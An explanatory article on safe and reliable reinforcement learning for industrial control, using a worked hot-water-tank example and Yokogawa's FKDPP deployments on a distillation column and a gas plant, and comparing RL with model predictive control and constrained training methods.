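# Safe and reliable reinforcement learning for industrial control, including multi-agent controllers in energy plants

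## What does a learned controller do in a plant?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning that trains a controller by trial and reward. The controller acts on a system and receives a numerical reward for the result, and a training algorithm adjusts it to earn higher rewards. Industrial control means keeping temperatures, pressures, levels and flows where a plant needs them while demand, raw materials and weather change. Engineers have automated it since the 1920s with simple feedback rules, and since the 1970s also with controllers that optimise over a mathematical model of the plant. Learned controllers are newer and now set valves and setpoints in some chemical, gas and heating plants. An engineer writes the reward and the training procedure, but training produces the rule that runs the equipment. The damage a bad rule can do depends largely on the safeguards between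 it and the process.

### The layers of plant control

An invented plant, small enough to work out by hand, will serve as the example. A tank stores hot water for a few buildings, and every 3 minutes its temperature T, in °C, changes to

T' = T + 2u − w

The heater command u runs from 0 (off) to 1 (full power). The demand w is how much the buildings cool the tank by drawing heat, from 0 to 1.5 °C per step. The controller sets u before observing w. The tank has to stay between 45 and 85 °C, and 65 °C is best for the buildings. With no demand, full power warms the water by 2 °C per step. The heater can always keep up with demand, since u = 0.75 balances the largest w. It cannot cool the tank, so an overheated tank cools only when the buildings draw heat.

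At the lowest level, any plant has sensors, which measure the process, and actuators such as valves, pumps and heaters, which change it. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a manual from the US standards institute NIST, describes the control loop that connects them. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the desired value, and sends a command to the actuator.

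In most loops that controller is a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) puts the share at over 95% of loops in process control. Engineers developed the three terms in response to successive problems, as Skogestad (2023) recounts in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*. The first automatic controllers switched fully on or off, which made the process oscillate. Proportional action, which sets the command in proportion to the error between setpoint and measurement, avoided the oscillation but left a steady offset. For example, with the rule u = 0.1 × (65 − T) and a constant demand of 0.75, the tank settles at 61.25 °C. This is because the heater needs a command of 0.375 to balance the demand, and the rule gives that only when the error is 3.75 °C. Integral action accumulates the past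 error and keeps raising the command until the offset disappears. Derivative action responds to how fast the error changes, though process plants rarely use it. None of these terms represents a limit, so engineers can make a PID loop respect a maximum temperature only indirectly, through tuning, as *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) points out.

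The loops run on industrial computers. A small plant may need only a programmable logic controller (PLC), which reads the sensors, runs the PID calculations and drives the actuators. A refinery or power station generally has a distributed control system (DCS), in which a supervisory computer sends setpoints to many local controllers and collects their data. Operators watch and adjust the process from screens.

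Supervisory control chooses the setpoints. According to *Understand Advanced Process Control*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), a PID loop handles one variable, while the supervisory layer considers a set of variables and how each affects a whole process unit. One method at this level is model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller for the tank would use the equation above and a forecast of demand. At each step it would search for the sequence of future heater commands that keeps the predicted temperature near its setpoint without abrupt changes, subject to 45 ≤ T ≤ 85 at every predicted step. It would apply only the first command, then solve the problem again 3 minutes later from a fresh measurement. The controller therefore accounts for the limits when choosing commands, but how well it keeps them depends on how accurately its model and forecast predict the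 plant. Some plants add an optimisation layer on top, which picks the most economical setpoints. According to Skogestad, most plants don't have this layer, and either staff make those choices by hand or the control layer makes them.

These layers work at different speeds, which Skogestad (2022) gives as seconds for PID, minutes for supervisory control and an hour for optimisation. Neighbouring loops of similar speed interfere with each other and may oscillate, so Skogestad recommends an upper loop 4 to 10 times slower than the one beneath it. If the tank's controller issues a new heater command every 3 minutes, a lower loop that regulates the heater's power with a time constant of 45 seconds completes about 98% of each change before the next command arrives. A learned controller in the supervisory layer needs the same separation in speed from neighbouring loops.

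Other equipment responds when control has failed. An alarm calls an operator. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the UK safety regulator HSE, says that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. In the worst case, with full heat and no demand, an alarm at 80 °C would leave 7.5 minutes before the tank reached 85 °C. Operators do not always respond correctly. HSE's *Control systems* puts the typical chance of failure when an alarm requires action at 1 in 10, and the best that careful design can achieve at 1 in 100. An interlock blocks a command that could start a hazard, such as heating an empty tank. A trip acts once a variable passes a set value, for instance by cutting the heater's power, and normally stays tripped until someone resets it. A safety instrumented system is a formally engineered set of such trips, with its own sensors, logic and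 final switches or valves. It is often independent of ordinary control, so that a fault in ordinary control does not disable it, and it is covered by its own international standard.

### Targets, operating limits and hazard limits

For the tank, 65 °C is a quality target, and missing it means less comfort or higher costs. The operating limits are 45 and 85 °C, and outside them the tank no longer runs as designed. A hazard limit is the point where danger to people or equipment begins. For the tank, it might be 95 °C, close to boiling, where a separate trip cuts the power.

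Real plants mix safety limits with other operating limits. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* describes a typical normal operating zone, such as 100–120 °C, that combines safety, quality and other considerations. According to the article, a badly designed table of limits leaves staff unsure whether a number is a safe limit, an operating limit or an alarm point. *Writing in the Margins* (Ogle and Walters, 2021) points out that processes occasionally stray outside their normal operating limits, and that a plant needs to know which parts of the range between operating and safe limits it can tolerate for a while. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, expects employers to document the limits beyond which a process counts as upset and to estimate what could happen beyond them.

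The classification matters for a learned controller because its designers must decide which numbers enter the reward, which are limits the controller must never violate for a higher reward, and which belong to equipment it cannot control. If they mistake the 95 °C trip for the working limit, the controller may treat the 10 °C below the trip as part of its normal operating range.

### How reinforcement learning works

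In RL, the *state* is the information that describes the plant at a given moment, which for the tank is just T. The *action* is the command u. The *policy*, now often a neural network, is the rule that turns the state into an action, and the *reward* is the number that scores each step. Process engineers often minimise a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed, and *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) does the same.

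The state should contain everything in the past that helps predict the next step, a condition called the Markov assumption. If demand peaks every morning, the state should include the hour of the day as well as the temperature. If a process responds with a delay, the state should also include past measurements. Bloor and colleagues cite a polymerisation controller whose designers added historical data to the state for this reason.

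Training aims to maximize the expected total reward over time. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.99, a reward 14 steps ahead keeps 87% of its weight, and with γ = 0.9 only 23%. At full demand and with the heater off, the tank takes 14 steps (42 minutes) to fall from 65 °C to below 45 °C. Even if the reward includes a penalty for crossing the limit, a low γ can therefore give little weight to a breach that far ahead.

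The *value* of a state, V(T), is the discounted total that a policy can expect from that state onwards. A companion quantity, Q(T, u), is the total to expect after taking action u now and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, marked with a star, the two satisfy

Q\*(T, u) = expected value of [r + γV\*(T')], and V\*(T) = the largest Q\*(T, u) over all u.

Anyone who knows Q\* can therefore run the plant optimally by picking, in each state, the action with the highest Q\*.

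A computer can find Q\* by brute force for a plant this small. Half-degree steps from 45 to 85 °C give 81 temperatures, and with 11 heater levels there are 891 pairs to evaluate. Ten connected tanks would have about 10¹⁹ combinations of temperatures, and Bloor and colleagues note that a single distillation column may have hundreds of state variables. Brute force also requires the equation of the plant. Model-free RL learns from samples instead, so it needs neither the equation nor the enumeration. Each step produces a record of four numbers (T, u, the reward and T'), and the algorithm uses many such records to improve an estimate of Q, to adjust the policy directly, or to do both at once, as actor-critic methods do.

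A record contains information only about the action the controller took, so training has to include *exploration*, which means trying actions that the current estimate rates as inferior or that the controller has little data on. For example, the controller might send a random heater command at one step in ten. On a real tank at 84.5 °C, one random burst of full heat while nobody is drawing water raises the temperature to 86.5 °C. The learning procedure causes this breach of the temperature limit, however good the final policy is.

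MPC optimises while the plant runs, whereas RL does most of its computing beforehand and then needs very little computation to choose an action. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla et al., 2024) compares the two approaches and calls constraint handling "straightforward" for optimisation-based methods and "immature" for RL. The basic RL formulation limits the actions but has no separate constraint for variables such as temperature, so a temperature limit influences the policy only if the designer includes it in the reward.

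### A reward that pays only for cheap heat

Suppose the tank's owner wants a lower heating bill, and the engineer sets the reward to r = −u, which subtracts one point for each unit of heater command. No policy can score above zero, and a heater that never runs scores zero. So V\*(T) = 0 at every temperature and Q\*(T, u) = −u, which makes u = 0 the best action at 84 °C, 46 °C and even 44 °C, because the reward doesn't account for the lower temperature limit.

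The heat balance gives the size of the incentive. Adding up the tank equation over a period yields

total heater command = (final T − initial T + total demand) / 2

Over two hours (40 steps) with a steady demand of 0.75, a total of 30, and a starting temperature of 65 °C, a policy that ends at 65 °C uses 15 units. One that lets the water cool to 45 °C uses 5. One that leaves the heater off uses none, but the water crosses the limit after 81 minutes and ends at 35 °C. Training that works properly will produce this last policy, because it has the best score.

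When the price of heat varies, the same kind of reward can push the tank towards the other limit. Suppose a unit of heat costs 1 point at night and 3 by day. Warming the tank from 45 to 85 °C takes 20 units beyond the demand, and buying them at night for use by day saves 40 points. The reward has no penalty for exceeding 85 °C, so the policy will keep storing heat as long as that heat is likely to replace heat bought at the day price.

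Other control methods can also push a process towards its limits, because the cheapest way to run it often lies on a constraint, which engineers then call active. Where the constraint is hard, Skogestad prescribes a *backoff*, a gap between setpoint and limit that absorbs disturbances. The gap must be wider if the controller is slower. If the tank's controller holds a steady command of 0.375 and demand jumps from 0.75 to 1.5, the temperature drops by 0.75 °C before the next command. A setpoint of 45.75 °C keeps the temperature within the limit, provided that the next command is at least 0.75.

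Backoff, the gap between the setpoint and the limit, costs money. Better control reduces variation, so the setpoint can be moved closer to the limit. Some of a learned controller's savings can come from this smaller gap, but they then depend on the controller continuing to perform as well as it did when the gap was chosen.

### Safe and reliable

*Safe* here means that the controller keeps the plant within its operating limits, either at every step for any disturbance in the allowed range, or with a stated probability. Bloor and colleagues use the second version, requiring the state to stay within bounds with probability at least 1 − δ at each time step. The tank has 480 steps a day, so δ = 0.001 permits an average of about one step outside the bounds every two days. Research on "safe RL" emphasizes keeping within the limits during learning as well as afterwards, because exploration can take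 the plant outside them.

A *reliable* controller performs as intended over time and through faults, such as worn actuators and broken sensors. HSE defines a related quantity for protective equipment, safety integrity, as the probability that a system performs its required function under all stated conditions within a stated period. If the tank's sensor sticks at 60 °C, a policy that applies half power at 60 °C will keep applying it, and with no demand the real temperature will rise by 1 °C per step, from 60 to 85 °C in 75 minutes. The same policy may have stayed within every limit for a year while the sensor worked.

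A controller can be safe or reliable without being both. One that holds the tank at 50 °C regardless of what the buildings need is safe but does not do its job, while the heat-only policy from the previous example would consistently breach the lower limit. A good trip does not make a bad controller acceptable, because every excursion places another demand on the trip. HSE notes that failures in ordinary control raise the overall chance that protection will fail when needed.

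### How much authority a policy holds

A policy has the least authority when it only advises an operator, who sees a recommended heater command on a screen and accepts or ignores it. The closest arrangement in NIST's manual is the monitoring system, in which readings go to a person and sensors have no direct connection to actuators. Advice suits slow decisions, because nobody will think carefully about 480 recommendations a day. An operator who approves them all by habit has in effect given the policy control.

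At the next level the policy chooses setpoints and conventional controllers carry them out. For the tank, the policy might choose 60 °C and a PID loop would compute u. Engineers can restrict even a bad policy to setpoints within, say, 50–80 °C, but a badly tuned loop or an unusual demand may still carry the temperature past a limit. The policy should again act more slowly than the layer below it. Under the proportional rule given earlier, the tank closes a fifth of the remaining gap at each step, which gives a time constant of about 13 minutes, so the policy should leave most of an hour between setpoint changes. Bloor and colleagues describe a design of this type in which an RL policy sets the economic schedule and an MPC layer beneath it enforces the constraints.

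A policy with direct authority sets the control input u, such as a valve position. It can respond immediately and use combinations of commands that separate loops would not produce. Interlocks and trips may be the only safeguards between its output and the process, unless the designers add another check.

Some designs fall between these levels. A policy may adjust the gains of a PID controller, which still moves the valve. Lawrence and colleagues consider this a practical place to begin because it leaves the bottom layer as operators know it. Although the policy doesn't control the valve directly, badly chosen gains can still make the loop oscillate. In their January 2024 survey of process control, the few trials on physical equipment mostly adjusted PID gains or involved only a handful of variables, commonly on laboratory rigs of connected tanks.

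## Where does reinforcement learning run real plants, and why not use conventional control?

In Yokkaichi, Japan, a learned policy sets two valves on a full-size distillation column. Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, trained it with an RL algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). The same algorithm controls part of a gas plant in Saudi Arabia, and since November 2026 Yokogawa has sold RL control as a standard function of its distributed control system. FKDPP is unusual among industrial AI in that it sends commands to equipment. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Hiroaki Kanokogi of Yokogawa classed the vast majority of industrial AI as "problem analysis AI". Most of the published results come from Yokogawa and its partners. Their announcements either compare the policies with manual operation or make no comparison, so they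 don't show whether a conventional controller could have done as well.

### How FKDPP handles many valves

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed FKDPP in 2018 to learn from few trials on plants with many sensors and valves. Suppose a policy sets 10 valves and each has 5 possible positions. That makes 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, and a method that estimates a separate value for each would need far more data than anyone can collect. A factorial policy has one small rule per valve instead:

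π(a₁, …, a₁₀ | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × … × π₁₀(a₁₀ | s)

Here s is the state of the plant, aᵢ is the position of valve i, and πᵢ(aᵢ | s) is the probability of choosing that position. All ten rules use the same measurements, but each covers only 5 positions, so the algorithm evaluates 50 options in each state.

A split like this can miss good combinations. Suppose the reward is 3 when two valves are both at 40%, 5 when both are at 60%, and 0 when they differ. If each valve currently goes to 60% one time in five and to 40% otherwise, moving one valve to 60% gives an average reward of 0.2 × 5 = 1, while leaving it at 40% gives 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Training will then keep both valves at 40%. It reaches the better setting only if each valve already goes to 60% more than three times in eight.

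Dynamic policy programming, the other half of the name, limits how far one update can move the policy. The algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with the difference between the new policy and the old one. The best new policy under that penalty is

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) × exp(η Q(s, a))

where Q is the estimated value of the action and η sets the size of the step. Take a heater that is off half the time and at full power the other half. If a few noisy records suggest that full power is worth 1 point more, an update with η = 1 raises its share to 73%. An algorithm that always picked the action with the highest estimate would go straight to 100%, and one misleading batch of data could reverse its behaviour.

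The "kernel" in the name is a measure of similarity between states, which the algorithm uses to estimate the value of a new state from similar recorded states. This takes a lot of computation when a plant has many measurements. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) therefore used a closely related algorithm, FFDPP, which approximates the kernel to reduce the computation.

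They tested it on a commercial simulator of a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues, from acetic acid, ethylene and oxygen. The plant has eight sections, including a reactor, an absorber and a distillation column. It recycles unused ethylene and acetic acid, so a disturbance in one section can pass through the others and return. An earlier study, *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019), applied RL to a much smaller task on a simulated plant of this kind. Its agent used seven sensor readings from around the feed section to choose one setpoint, with the aim of recovering from a change in ethylene pressure.

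Zhu and colleagues trained a policy to control the whole plant in simulation. It was stable and raised production, with performance comparable to a state-of-the-art model-based controller. That is a good result for an algorithm that had no access to the plant's equations. But training still depended on those equations, because the simulator that produced the data contained them. An engineer who has such a simulator already has much of what a model-based controller needs.

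Training also has its own settings, such as η, and poor choices can spoil the result. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) returns to the vinyl acetate process with an algorithm designed to keep improving the policy even when its settings are poor. Tuning these settings adds to the number of learning trials. If an engineer tries 20 combinations at 30 trials each, the policy takes 600 trials rather than 30.

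### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The column, which belonged to the chemical company JSR, separates two substances with similar boiling points. Waste heat from other parts of the plant drives it, and steam makes up any shortfall. Using more waste heat saves steam, but the column must also hold its liquid level and keep its product within specification, and a sudden change in the weather can upset both. According to the Yokogawa presentation *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026), a PID loop controlled the liquid level while operators adjusted two waste-heat valves by hand. The plant had already tried MPC and rule-based automation on the column, without success.

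The project began in August 2020, and the policy did not control the column until January 2022. Yokogawa (2022) described the steps in between. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and used FKDPP to train a policy in it. Training took about 30 trials, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. The team then ran the policy against past operating data to see whether its commands were stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. Next, they ran it on live data from the column and checked stability and product quality. Veteran operators also judged whether the policy's instructions were satisfactory.

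Replaying old data can expose an absurd command, but it cannot show where the policy would have taken the plant, because the recorded measurements result from the operators' actions. Suppose the water tank held steady at 60 °C with the heater at half power, and the policy would have chosen 70%. After ten such steps the tank would have been 4 °C warmer, but the recording still shows 60 °C. A test on live data has the same weakness unless someone carries out the policy's commands. Review by the operators partly makes up for this, because they know from experience how the column tends to respond.

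For the trial, the team connected the policy to the plant's existing control system, CENTUM VP, and left the interlocks and other safety functions in place. It also planned what staff would do if the AI system malfunctioned. The policy controlled the column for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa and JSR reported that the product met its standards and went to customers, and that staff basically only had to monitor. Their announcement has no figures for how closely the policy held the liquid level or how often an interlock acted.

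The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for most of a year. In March 2023 ENEOS Materials, which had taken over this part of JSR, formally adopted the policy. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the policy had worked through seasonal swings of about 40 °C in outside temperature and that no problems had occurred. According to Chai, it had been in full operation for three years by July 2026. This longer record is far stronger evidence than the original 35 days, which were all in winter.

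The best-known result from the column is a 40% cut in steam use. In a footnote, Yokogawa defined the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level under manual control. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), an article by staff of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, applies the figure to the steam consumption of the whole column. If maintaining the level took only half of the column's steam, the saving for the whole column would be 20%. Because the baseline was manual control, any working automatic controller might have achieved some of the saving.

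Yokogawa's accounts also differ on whether the policy still learns. Donepudi and colleagues liken FKDPP to an engineer who is "constantly learning", but report that the policy went back into service after the shutdown without retraining. Chai lists zero model changes on one slide, but writes underneath that the model learned new dynamics after a plant modification. The 2023 announcement is clearer that the same model remained in use after the modifications. The policy in service is therefore probably fixed, and responds to new conditions only through the measurements it receives. This matters for safety because a policy that keeps learning may later behave differently from the version the team tested before putting it into service.

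### Several agents at a gas plant

The oil company Aramco used FKDPP for a larger task at its Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Raw natural gas often contains hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. An acid gas removal unit washes them out with an amine solution, then heats the solution with steam to drive the gases off for reuse of the solution. Reducing the circulation or the heating saves energy, but reducing either too far leaves acid gas in the product. The unit is therefore cheapest to run when the product is close to a quality limit.

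Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated FKDPP agents (separate learned controllers) were running the unit directly. The company had again trained them in a simulator and evaluated them before connecting them to CENTUM VP and its existing safety functions. It introduced them in three phases, one part of the unit after another, until they controlled the core process. Yokogawa reported that the unit used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, ran more steadily and needed much less manual intervention. It called these results initial and said a detailed evaluation was under way.

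The announcement leaves out most of what an engineer would need to judge the design. Yokogawa did not say how many agents there are, which valves or setpoints each one controls, or how they coordinate. They might share a reward, exchange measurements or take turns, and these arrangements fail in different ways. Coordination matters because the same solution passes through the whole unit, so an agent that saves steam in one place can leave another with a solution that absorbs less gas. Yokogawa also gave no baseline period, no figures for the acid gas left in the product and no count of limit breaches. The last two omissions matter most because a unit can use less steam simply by running closer to its quality limit.

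### From a service to a standard function

Yokogawa first sold FKDPP in February 2023 as software for its e-RT3 Plus edge controllers, small industrial computers installed near the equipment, with optional consulting and training (Yokogawa, 2023). Donepudi and colleagues describe a later version of the procedure, in which the customer supplies two years of process history and Yokogawa uses deep learning to build a simulator from it. FKDPP trains a policy in the simulator, and the customer receives the policy with a report. The policy then runs on a separate computer, the Control AI Station, which exchanges data with the plant's distributed control system.

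A simulator learned from history is quicker to build than one derived from design information, as at JSR, but the history has gaps. If operators kept a valve between 30 and 50% for two years, the data don't show what happens at 80%, and the simulator has to extrapolate. When a policy explores in such a simulator, 80% may look profitable only because the simulator is wrong there.

Version R7.02 of Yokogawa's CENTUM went on sale on 19 November 2026 with AI functions as standard, according to the company's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) gives more detail, but it is less certain because software wrote and published it without human review. It describes an "AI control block" inside the field control station, the computer that also runs the ordinary control loops. Operators monitor the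 block from their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. A second function estimates product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows, and runs on a separate station.

Moving the policy into the field controller removes one possible point of failure, the link to a separate computer, but a fault in that controller could stop the policy and the conventional loops together. According to Le Fil IA, Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, so many plants could adopt RL control. Each site will still need work, because the block comes without a policy for the customer's process. Someone has to build the simulator, write the reward and evaluate the result, and the article leaves the evaluation to the plant's operator.

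The production team at Yokkaichi said its fallback was simply to stop the AI and return to normal operation, which on that column meant experienced people setting two valves by hand. After several years of automatic control, those people will have had little practice, and newer colleagues may have had none. A plant that relies on this fallback would need to keep training people in manual control.

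### Cooling systems

Google was using learned models to control cooling equipment several years before the JSR trial. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, described a system that read thousands of sensors in a Google data centre every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that met a set of safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checked the commands again before carrying them out. An earlier version had only recommended actions to operators. The autonomous system's energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months as it collected more data.

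Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, applied the approach at two commercial sites with the equipment maker Trane and reported energy savings of about 9% and 13%, well below the figure for Google's own data centres. The baselines differ, so the gap doesn't measure how well the method transfers, but a plant manager should not expect 30% savings from a building that already runs well.

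In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on stored operating data and used it to control air-cooling units in a working data centre. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, the policy cut cooling energy by 14 to 21% without breaching a safety or operating constraint. Researchers have also tried RL on the energy supply of the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt, and in coal-fired power stations with policies trained on stored data.

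Cooling is a relatively safe place to start using RL, because rooms and water loops warm up slowly and conventional controls can usually take over. It also shows how similar RL and MPC can be. Google's 2018 system predicted the outcomes of candidate actions and picked the best one that met the constraints, which is close to what MPC does. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic and colleagues (2018), also at Google, used an MPC controller and still called their method reinforcement learning. They learned a simple linear model of a server floor from a few hours of cautious exploration, and the controller used it to run the floor more efficiently than the existing PID controllers had.

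### Could model predictive control do the same job?

The main objection to RL in a plant is that MPC already handles limits explicitly. Bloor and colleagues add that standard RL does not inherently provide a stability guarantee or tracking without a lasting offset, both of which process engineers expect.

The offset arises for the same reason as under proportional control. A policy that reads only the tank's temperature and has learned to hold 65 °C at one steady demand will settle at a different temperature when demand changes. The designer can fix this by adding the accumulated error to the state, which in effect restores integral action.

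Simulated comparisons mostly favour MPC when its model is accurate. PC-Gym (Bloor et al., 2024) is a set of simulated chemical processes on which researchers can run RL algorithms and a nonlinear MPC controller on the same task. The MPC controller has the exact equations of the simulated process, so its score is an approximate upper bound, and the RL algorithms fell short of it on processes such as a stirred reactor and a crystalliser. Arroyo et al. (2022) compared the two methods more closely in *Reinforced model predictive control (RL-MPC) for building energy management*, training RL on the same model that MPC used for prediction and then running both on a simulated building. RL violated the constraints, but a hybrid of the two methods stayed within them and performed about as well as MPC.

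Exact models are rare outside simulators. Suppose that, to save heat, an MPC controller always chooses the smallest command that keeps the tank's next temperature at 45 °C or above, even if demand jumps to 1.5. That command is u = (46.5 − T) / 2, or zero above 46.5 °C. At a demand of 0.75 the tank settles at 45.75 °C, and no permitted demand can take it below the limit. If scale then builds up on the heater, so that full power warms the water by only 1.6 °C per step, the tank settles at 45.56 °C instead. A jump in demand to 1.5 takes it to 44.81 °C, and if that demand lasts, the temperature falls to 44.63 °C. The tank stays below the limit for as long as demand remains at 1.5, even though the limit is still in the controller's equations.

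An RL policy trained on a simulator of the clean heater could make the same mistake. One trained on heaters ranging from clean to scaled could learn to keep a wider margin. MPC can do this too. With 1.6 in place of 2 in the formula, the tank stays at or above 45 °C with either heater, but the controller keeps an extra 0.15 °C of margin when the heater is clean. Which controller does better therefore depends on whether its designer has allowed for the scale.

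RL has a stronger case where accounting for uncertainty makes the MPC problem too hard to solve in time. Bloor and colleagues cite a study by Petsagkourakis and colleagues of a biological batch process that was partly random and for which the available model was inaccurate. The researchers trained a policy on the approximate model, then continued training it on the true process. The policy outperformed nonlinear MPC because it coped better with the randomness and the model's errors. On a real plant, however, the extra batches needed for the second stage of training cost money and carry risk.

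Computing time matters only in some plants. For the tank, either controller needs a tiny fraction of the 3 minutes between commands. But in a plant with ten pumps that are each either on or off, planning 12 steps ahead involves 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶, possible schedules. Optimisation software rules out most of them without trying them, but it may still take longer than the time available, whereas a trained policy needs only one pass through its network. The speed of the process relative to price changes also matters. Bloor and colleagues point out that if a process settles much faster than prices change, choosing its setpoints becomes a series of separate decisions, and simpler optimisation methods are enough. RL becomes useful when the process and the prices change at similar speeds, as when a plant stores heat for the evening peak.

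Yokogawa's own argument for RL is based on engineering effort. According to Donepudi and colleagues, a conventional advanced control project takes seven to eight months and needs extensive step tests, in which engineers deliberately move a valve and record the response. The first RL project at JSR, however, took 18 months. Later projects should be faster, particularly if they use simulators learned from stored data, but an MPC controller can also use a model learned from such data, as it did on Google's server floor.

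Some designs keep MPC and use RL to correct its weak point, the model. Bloor and colleagues describe work by Zhang and Li in which an RL agent continually updated the parameters of an MPC controller's model as the plant changed, for instance as a catalyst lost activity. The MPC controller still chose the commands and applied the limits. On the tank, if full power came to yield 1.6 °C instead of 2, such an agent would correct the number in the formula. A bad correction could still cause a breach, but engineers can restrict the agent to plausible values, say between 1.5 and 2.

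The column at Yokkaichi is the strongest evidence for RL, because MPC had already failed there. Yokogawa has not published why it failed. The model may have been poor, the project may have had too little time, or the column may be beyond what a conventional controller can handle. Yokogawa could narrow this down by running a carefully built MPC controller in the simulator used to train FKDPP, with the same weather and limits, and publishing the steam use, the variation in liquid level and the number of limit breaches for both controllers.

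## How can an operating limit be built into training?

The simplest way to train a policy to keep a plant within an operating limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the plant is outside it. The right penalty is hard to find, so much of the research on safe RL sets a budget for breaches and uses the training algorithm to find the penalty. In simulation, these methods can usually bring the average number of breaches close to the budget. But the average can be close to the budget even when a few days are very bad, and requirements that rule out such days are harder to train for and reduce performance more.

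### A penalty in the reward

For the tank, the reward r = −u led to a policy that let the water go cold. The engineer could change it to r = −u − p·c, where c is 1 in any step that ends outside 45–85 °C and 0 otherwise, and p is the penalty. Suppose each training run lasts an hour (20 steps) and starts at 45 °C. At a steady demand of 0.75, holding the temperature takes 7.5 units of heat and so lowers the total reward by 7.5, while leaving the heater off lowers it by 20p. With p = 0.5, the penalties total 10, so the policy keeps the tank warm. But at a demand of 1.5, holding the temperature takes 15 units, so the policy gets a higher reward by letting the tank go cold, just when the buildings need the most heat. A change in the price of heat can also change which option gives the higher reward.

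A huge penalty causes a different problem. A day's heating at average demand counts for 180 points, so with p = 1,000 a single breach outweighs more than five days of heating. Random exploration will cause some breaches whatever the policy does, and their number varies from run to run. That variation can hide the much smaller differences in heating cost that the policy should learn from.

The range between too small a penalty and too large a one can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot ran well but spent a lot of time outside the area. With a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

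### A budget for breaches

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) keeps the limit separate from the reward. Each step has a reward r and also a cost c, which here measures harm rather than money. Training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce and d is the budget. A plant with several limits can have a cost and a budget for each.

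For the tank, c is again 1 for each step outside the limits. The owner might allow 1% of the day's 480 steps, which gives d = 4.8. Counting all these steps equally is better than discounting them, because with γ = 0.99 and days that start at midnight, a breach at 8 p.m. would count less than 2% as much as one at midnight.

Linear programming can solve a CMDP exactly if the model is known and the problem is small, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. The unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state, and the total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. The tank has 891 pairs of temperature and heater level, so it would be easy to solve this way.

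The best policy may have to choose at random between actions. Suppose a careful policy breaches the limits for 2 steps a day, and another policy uses less heat but breaches them for 10. Using the second policy on 35% of days brings the average to exactly the budget of 4.8 steps a day, and saves more heat than using the careful one every day. Optimising with a budget for the average can therefore favour a policy that exceeds the budget on some days.

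### Adjusting the price of a breach

Larger problems need RL, and the most common approach is the Lagrangian method. It combines the reward and the budget in one expression,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ is a penalty that changes during training. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. It runs the current policy and improves it as if the reward were r − λc.
2. It compares the measured cost with the budget and sets λ to λ + α(J_C − d), or to zero if that is negative. The constant α sets how fast λ changes.

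The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price. λ rises while the policy exceeds the operating limit and falls while the policy is within it. Engineers can add this method to an ordinary RL program with few changes, which helps explain its popularity.

However, λ responds late. Suppose, as a simple model, that each policy update changes the average number of breaching steps per day by 4(1 − λ). At λ = 0, breaches carry no penalty, and the search for cheaper heat adds 4 breaching steps per update. At λ = 1 the number stays constant, and above that it falls. With α = 0.05 and a policy that starts exactly on budget, training goes as follows.

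| Updates | Breaching steps per day | Price λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 1.01 |
| 7 | 4.7 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.55 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 4.2 | 0.46 |
| 19 | 9.6 | 1.18 |

By the seventh update, breaches are back at the allowed level, but the penalty weight is twice what is needed because it has added up all the earlier excess. The policy then becomes overcautious and wastes heat until the weight has come down, by which time it is too low again.

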